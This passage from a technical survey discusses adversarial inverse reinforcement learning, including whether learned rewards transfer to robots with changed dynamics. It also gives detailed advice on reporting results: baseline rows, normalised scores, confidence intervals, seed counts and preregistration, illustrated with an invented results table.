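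Rolland and colleagues give a condition that keeps the comparison between actions. They subtract every other action's transition table from the first action's, stack the differences, and require the resulting matrix to have rank |S| − 1. The rank is 0 for x and y, and 2, as required, for the three-state example. Independent random tables for each action would almost always satisfy this condition too, so AIRL's reward is probably identifiable in the random worlds that Zhang and colleagues consider. Mazes and robots differ from those worlds because one step leads only to nearby states, so nearly every table entry is zero. Zhang and colleagues allow for obstacles that put zeros in a limited number of rows, and find that the singular values move away from 1 as barriers widen.

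#### The choice of policy optimiser

The experiments in the two papers are more useful than the rank condition. They used PPO and SAC, both within AIRL and for retraining, on mazes with moved or added walls and on ants with disabled or lengthened legs.

Within AIRL, SAC copied the expert faster and more accurately than PPO. But policies trained on the rewards learned with SAC did poorly in the new environments, whichever algorithm trained them. The rewards learned with PPO transferred much better, and policies retrained on them with SAC came close to the oracle in all five tests. As in the relearning experiments, better imitation went with a worse reward. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons, including Hoshino and colleagues', underrated AIRL by using an unsuitable algorithm either to learn the reward or to retrain on it.

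The two papers explain the result differently. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to the entropy term in SAC, which it says mixes the expert's policy into the reward. That is doubtful, because AIRL's derivation assumes maximum-entropy learning. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the extra variance from reweighting data collected by older policies, but standard SAC doesn't reweight its data. Alternatively, SAC may have improved so quickly that the discriminator was trained on little unskilled behaviour, so the resulting reward couldn't guide an untrained policy. AIRL also ran for longer with PPO than with SAC, at 10 million steps versus 3 million on the ant. An experiment that controlled both the number of steps and the mix of behaviour in the discriminator's training data would help separate these explanations.

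### Where physical robots break the assumptions

The theorems about several experts assume that every environment has the same finite set of states and actions. A robot's joint angles and speeds are continuous, and a replacement body may have different sensors or motors. A robot with a disabled leg fits the theory better than one with a new leg, because it can keep the same states and commands.

The learner also has to know the dynamics. Researchers can read them from a small simulator but must estimate them for a real machine, and small errors can make the estimated matrix pass the rank test when the true one fails. Rolland and colleagues guard against this by checking how far the estimated matrix is from failing. If every estimated transition table is within ε of the truth, that margin has to exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions.

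Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator are another source of error. The theory assumes that the expert makes mistakes at a known rate and discounts the future by a known amount. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) show that a learner that assumes the wrong discount factors may find no reward that fits the experts, or may find a single reward, unique up to a constant, that is wrong. The second outcome is worse because a unique answer looks correct. They also found that with more than two experts, few combinations of discount factors fitted the behaviour at all, so adding experts can reveal the mistake.

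Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to imperfect experts, provided that each expert's behaviour is optimal for some reward close to the true one. The bound on the loss then grows by an amount proportional to the expert's shortfall, and more demonstrations don't reduce this added amount. This matters for damaged robots because learning from several bodies requires someone who can operate each of them well, and a person who drives an intact robot expertly may be clumsy with one that has lost two legs. Changing an object's mass or a floor's friction is a more practical way to vary the dynamics, since the operator's skill is more likely to carry over, but it may not reveal what the robot should do after it is damaged.

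## How results should be reported

A results table can mislead even if every number in it is correct. It may compare an agent that trained on the damaged robot with one that did not, or present the score of the policy trained alongside the reward as if it were a new policy's score. Most rules in this section add a label, row or column to prevent a particular mistake.

### Label what moved and count the practice

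Each row of a results table should show whether the agent carried the policy, the reward or both into the new environment. A row labelled only "AIRL" could refer to AIRL's old policy or to a new policy trained on its reward, and their scores can be very different. Szot and colleagues put the label next to the method's name, as in "AIRL (Reward)" and "AIRL (Policy)".

Results tables should list the amount of new experience in the same row as the score. Yu and colleagues retrained an ant for 18 million steps on the damaged body and ran other policies directly, with no further training, but they report the step counts in an appendix rather than beside the scores.

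Steps are a better unit than episodes for reporting how much training an agent has had. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that one agent may spend 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode while another reaches the goal in 100. After one episode each, the first agent has had about 100 times as much practice.

The maximum length of an episode also affects the scores. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm on Mountain Car, a hill-climbing task, with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits made the average look better and the runs look more alike, because they capped how badly any run could score. A short limit would also make a robot that gets stuck against a moved wall look better than it is.

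### Rows that rule out other explanations

A high or low score after retraining usually has several possible explanations. Each of these rows helps to rule one out:

| Row | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Blaming the reward when the damaged robot can't do any better |
| Random policy | Crediting a method with points that any movement earns |
| Old policy, run directly | Crediting retraining when the old policy already worked |
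| Old policy, fine-tuned on the learned reward | Assuming that a new policy is the best use of the reward |
| New policy trained from scratch without the learned reward | Crediting the reward with the effect of practice |
| Co-trained policy, original environment | Expecting transfer from a method that never learned the task |
| New policy trained on the learned reward, original environment | Blaming the new dynamics for a reward that can't train a second policy anywhere |

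Training from scratch without the learned reward requires another reward signal, such as 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The oracle, by contrast, trains on the full true reward.

The last two rows must be separate because a policy trained together with a reward can perform perfectly while new policies trained on that reward fail, as happened with guided cost learning.

Published tables rarely include all of these. Fu and colleagues' transfer tests include an oracle and a directly run policy but no random or fine-tuned policy. Yu and colleagues tested a random policy only before the dynamics changed. Szot and colleagues fine-tuned their policies but did not train an oracle.

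### How much of the gap did retraining close?

Raw returns are hard to compare across robots, so a table should also give a normalised score:

score = (method − best direct policy) / (oracle − best direct policy)

This is the rescaled score introduced earlier, with the best directly run policy as the baseline. A negative score means retraining did worse than running an old policy.

The published returns give these scores for PEMIRL and AIRL, with Yu and colleagues' expert as PEMIRL's oracle:

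- PEMIRL, disabled ant: (152.62 + 27.86) / (331.17 + 27.86) = 0.50
- AIRL, disabled ant: (130.3 + 58.8) / (315.5 + 58.8) = 0.51
- PEMIRL, maze: (−9.04 + 28.61) / (−5.37 + 28.61) = 0.84

Yu and colleagues write that the agent trained on PEMIRL's reward "outperforms other methods" in these tests, a comparison with the alternatives in the table, all of which failed. For the ant, the agent also recovered half the gap between the best direct policy and the expert, which shows how it did relative to what the damaged robot could have done. Readers need both comparisons to decide whether to rely on the method.

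The score depends on the floor, the return that counts as 0. These are PEMIRL's scores with different floors:

| Floor | Disabled ant | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Best direct policy | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| PEMIRL's own policy, run directly | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Best other retrained policy | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Random policy, original environment | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Zero return | 0.46 | 1.68 |

The bottom row is the method's return divided by the expert's. This ratio is a reasonable summary for the ant, but all returns in the maze are negative, so a worse policy gets a higher ratio there. The random policy's row is only a rough guide because its return comes from a different environment.

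For the ant, the choice among these floors makes little difference because all of them are low compared with the expert's return. A stronger direct policy would make a large difference. If Yu and colleagues had included a policy trained on many bodies that earned 200 on the damaged ant, PEMIRL's score would have been −0.36. Researchers can therefore raise a method's score by leaving out strong direct policies or by training the oracle badly.

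The score also becomes unstable when the old policy is nearly as good as the oracle. LocoFormer averaged 0.96 on unfamiliar robots, and the experts averaged 0.99. With these as the old policy and the oracle, a retrained policy that reached 0.97 would score 0.33, and one that reached 0.95, only 0.02 lower, would score −0.33. Publishing the raw returns alongside the score lets readers see when the gap is this small and choose another floor.

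### What five runs can establish

Yu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 11.75 over five runs for the retrained ant. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) distinguishes the standard deviation, which describes how much runs differ from each other, from a confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty in their average. More runs narrow the interval but not the standard deviation.

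For a small number of runs n, Patterson and colleagues give the 95 per cent interval as

mean ± t × (standard deviation) / √n

The multiplier t is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten, and approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. For five runs it is 2.78, so the ant's average return is 152.6 ± 14.6. Using 1.96, as the microrobot paper does, would give ± 10.3, which is too narrow for so few runs.

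The policy and the expert used in the normalised score are uncertain too. If the runs are independent and the errors roughly normal, combining all three uncertainties gives PEMIRL a 95 per cent interval of about 0.46 to 0.55 on the ant and 0.78 to 0.90 in the maze. These intervals cover only the variation among the runs used to calculate them, and Yu and colleagues' other maze result, −14.13, would give a score of 0.62, well below the maze interval.

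Fu and colleagues report no spread for AIRL's score of 0.51, so there is no basis for ranking it above PEMIRL's 0.50, even ignoring the differences between the experiments.

The number of runs a study needs depends on the size of the difference it is looking for. For two methods whose runs have standard deviation σ, the usual formula for detecting a true difference Δ is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

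runs per method, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, works through an example with a σ of 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points then needs 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 needs 44 and a gain of 2 needs 99. On the disabled ant, PEMIRL beat the other retrained agents by at least 191 points, about 16 times its standard deviation. Five runs are enough to establish that difference, so the weakness of the comparison lies in the choice of rivals.

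#### Rare failures

These formulas can mislead if a method usually works but occasionally fails badly. Patterson and colleagues found this with DQN, a standard learning algorithm, on a navigation task called PuddleWorld, where about 5 per cent of runs did very poorly. The chance of seeing no such failure is about 60 per cent with ten runs (0.95¹⁰) and 77 per cent with five. A researcher who saw only good runs would overestimate the average and report a misleadingly narrow interval.

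A bootstrap interval assumes less about the shape of the data, but it doesn't solve the problem, because it can't reflect a failure that none of the runs had. The bootstrap draws new samples from the existing runs thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of their averages.

Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, criticised the field for comparing averages and medians without reporting the uncertainty that comes from using few runs. They recommended bootstrap intervals and the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging. They also proposed performance profiles, which show the share of runs that exceed each score. Their advice has become standard. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, uses five seeds (runs with different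 random numbers) and calls the interquartile mean with bootstrap intervals the "community accepted way" to report results.

The interquartile mean suits large collections of tasks, where a few trivial or impossible ones would distort an average, but it is a poor choice for repeated runs on one damaged robot. If 4 of 20 retrained policies make the robot fall over, the interquartile mean leaves out all four falls because it discards the lowest five scores. Reporting a performance profile or the lowest score would show that the robot sometimes falls.

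Other recent papers use more runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports that the average half-width of a 95 per cent interval fell from about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. The order of the methods was still unclear with three seeds, and the main results use ten. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) runs every version of its method on the same 50 seeds and averages the differences between runs that share a seed. When all 50 runs reached a milestone, the 95 per cent interval for the chance of reaching it still extended down to 92.9 per cent. The same calculation for five successes in five runs would give a lower limit of 57 per cent.

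#### Rewards vary as well as policies

Reward learning has two sources of random variation. Learning the reward again from the same demonstrations may give a different reward, and training two policies on one reward may give different policies. If a study learns R rewards and trains K policies on each, the standard error of its overall average is

√(σ_reward² / R + σ_policy² / (R × K))

Suppose σ_reward is 30 and σ_policy is 10. Learning one reward and training 20 policies on it gives a true standard error of 30.1. The researcher would see only the variation between policies and report a standard error of 2.2. Learning 20 rewards and training one policy on each also takes 20 retraining runs, but the standard error is 7.1 and the researcher can estimate it from the results.

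A paper should therefore report both R and K and explain how the rewards were chosen. "Five runs" could mean five rewards or five policies trained on one reward. For example, Gleave and colleagues trained nine policies on one reward for each version of AIRL.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated their whole method for each of three seeds, including the language model's design of the reward, so their standard errors reflect variation in both the features and the weights. But three runs leave a lot of uncertainty. In the insulin task, the TAC of 0.27 for the directly written reward has a standard error of 0.29. A 95 per cent interval from three runs extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, so this one runs from about −0.98 to beyond 1, which covers nearly the whole possible range. Their method's advantage may well be real, but three runs can't establish it in this task.

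### A study with its tests fixed in advance

Researchers who examine many comparisons can report only the ones that worked. They can prevent this by registering their tests, which means publishing them before the results exist. A good recent example is *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), a study of rewards found by automated search in small grid worlds with keys and doors. The searched rewards supplement the task's own reward and do not come from demonstrations, so the results are not evidence about IRL, but the same reporting would suit a transfer experiment.

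Each candidate reward responds to four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Metoyer searched for candidates that helped agents learn two training tasks, using both random search and CMA-ES, which concentrates on promising candidates. Metoyer then tested one reward from each search on both training tasks and a held-out task, with 20 new seeds per method and task. The code, seeds, selection rule and final tests were in a public repository before the search began.

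Under the plan, a difference counted as a meaningful improvement only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 0.05 in the average success rate over training. The second condition excluded tiny but reliable differences. The p-values were adjusted for the number of comparisons by Holm's method, which, for three tests, multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1. On the held-out task, the CMA-ES reward met both conditions in all three registered comparisons, which were with the random-search reward, a novelty bonus and the task reward alone. On the training tasks, it met them in four of six comparisons. The two failures were both against the random-search reward, and Metoyer reports them prominently, adding that they do not prove the two rewards equivalent.

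As with the disabled ant, a method could beat its rivals without solving the task. Only 4 of the 20 agents with the CMA-ES reward solved the held-out task. All 20 solved it with an older reward to which Metoyer had added task-specific events, such as opening the locked door. The paper labels this comparison, which was not a registered test, as descriptive, and labels analyses that Metoyer thought of later as exploratory.

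The study also shows why the final test needs new seeds. During the search, each candidate trained with three seeds per task, and the three best CMA-ES candidates all scored higher than the three best from random search. With ten new seeds per task, all three CMA-ES candidates scored lower than before and the order reversed. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to favour lucky ones, though Metoyer notes that this doesn't explain why the random-search candidates improved. Learned rewards carry a similar risk if researchers tune an algorithm on the same damaged robot they later use for the test.

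Even with twenty seeds, the final comparison could not show which search method is better, because it used only one reward from each. A measure chosen in advance can also be a poor one. In another test, Metoyer gave agents an action that refilled the reward without penalty, and correctly predicted that learning would collapse. Metoyer had also decided before the test that using this action more than once per episode would be a descriptive sign of the exploit, but even an agent acting at random would have done that. Metoyer reports this problem and relies instead on the fall in the success rate.

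### When nobody knows the true reward

Outside a benchmark, there is usually no true reward for training an oracle or scoring the result. The return under the learned reward is not a substitute, because an agent that exploits an error in the learned reward will still score highly. A paper should label this return as a measure of whether training optimised the learned reward.

Researchers can instead measure outcomes, such as whether the robot delivered the parcel, how often it fell and how much energy it used, provided they choose the outcomes before training. The normalised score also works with success rates, and a skilled human operator can replace the oracle. In the largest cube that Szot and colleagues tested, new policies trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded 78 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the best direct policy. If a skilled operator always succeeded, BC-IRL's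 reward would score 0.57. AIRL's reward, with a success rate of 34 per cent, would score −0.29.

When a goal, such as driving considerately, has no simple measure, people can compare recordings of the new policy, the old policy and a human operator without knowing which is which. Researchers should report how they selected the recordings, who judged them and how often the judges agreed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' measure of agreement between rankings can summarise the judgements. Researchers who rely on behaviour alone should claim success at the task and leave open whether they recovered the reward.

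### A model results table

In an invented study with invented numbers, a four-legged robot learns from 50 demonstrations to carry a parcel to a shelf, and then one of its legs locks. The researchers learn ten rewards, train three new policies on each, and average the three results before calculating anything else. The other rows use ten independent runs. The true reward is known because the task is simulated. The researchers decided in advance to compare the new policies with the best direct policy.

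| Policy | Carried over | Steps on damaged robot | Return, intact | Return, damaged (95% interval) | Lowest of ten, damaged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 0 | 8 | 6 ± 1 | 4 | −0.68 |
| Co-trained | Policy | 0 | 92 | 30 ± 5 | 18 | −0.20 |
| Cloned | Policy | 0 | 88 | 40 ± 4 | 31 | 0 |
| Co-trained, fine-tuned | Both | 3 million | – | 60 ± 12 | 22 | 0.40 |
| New, learned reward | Reward | 10 million | 86 | 70 ± 9 | 38 | 0.60 |
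| New, reward for delivery only | Nothing | 10 million | 52 | 45 ± 10 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Oracle | True reward | 10 million | 95 | 90 ± 2 | 85 | 1 |

The random policy earns almost nothing, so the other returns are not a by-product of aimless movement.

The co-trained policy nearly matches the oracle on the intact robot, with a return of 92, but its return falls to 30 when the leg locks. These results show that the method learned to imitate but that the policy generalises poorly to this injury.

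The cloned policy performs better with the damage and sets the floor at 40. If the researchers had left it out, the floor would have been 30 and the learned reward's score would have been 0.67 instead of 0.60.

Fine-tuning closes 40 per cent of the gap with less than a third of the practice that the new policies get, so it may be the better choice if practice is limited. The table can't show which approach would do better with equal practice.

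New policies trained on the learned reward earn 86 on the intact robot, so the reward can be used to train a second policy. On the damaged robot they earn 70, well above the cloned policy. Allowing for the uncertainty in all three returns, the score is between about 0.4 and 0.8. But the policies trained on one of the ten rewards averaged 38, slightly worse than the cloned policy.

The new policies rewarded only for delivery trained for the same 10 million steps and reached 45. Most of the improvement therefore came from the learned reward, with little from practice with a simple reward.

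The oracle loses only 5 points when the leg locks, so the damaged robot can still do the task well. The policies trained on the learned reward fall 9 points short of the oracle on the intact robot and 20 points short on the damaged one. The change in dynamics therefore adds 11 points to the shortfall.

The researchers could summarise their main result as follows: "After one leg locked, new policies trained on the learned rewards for 10 million steps closed 60 per cent of the gap between the best existing policy and an oracle, but one of the ten rewards gave no improvement."
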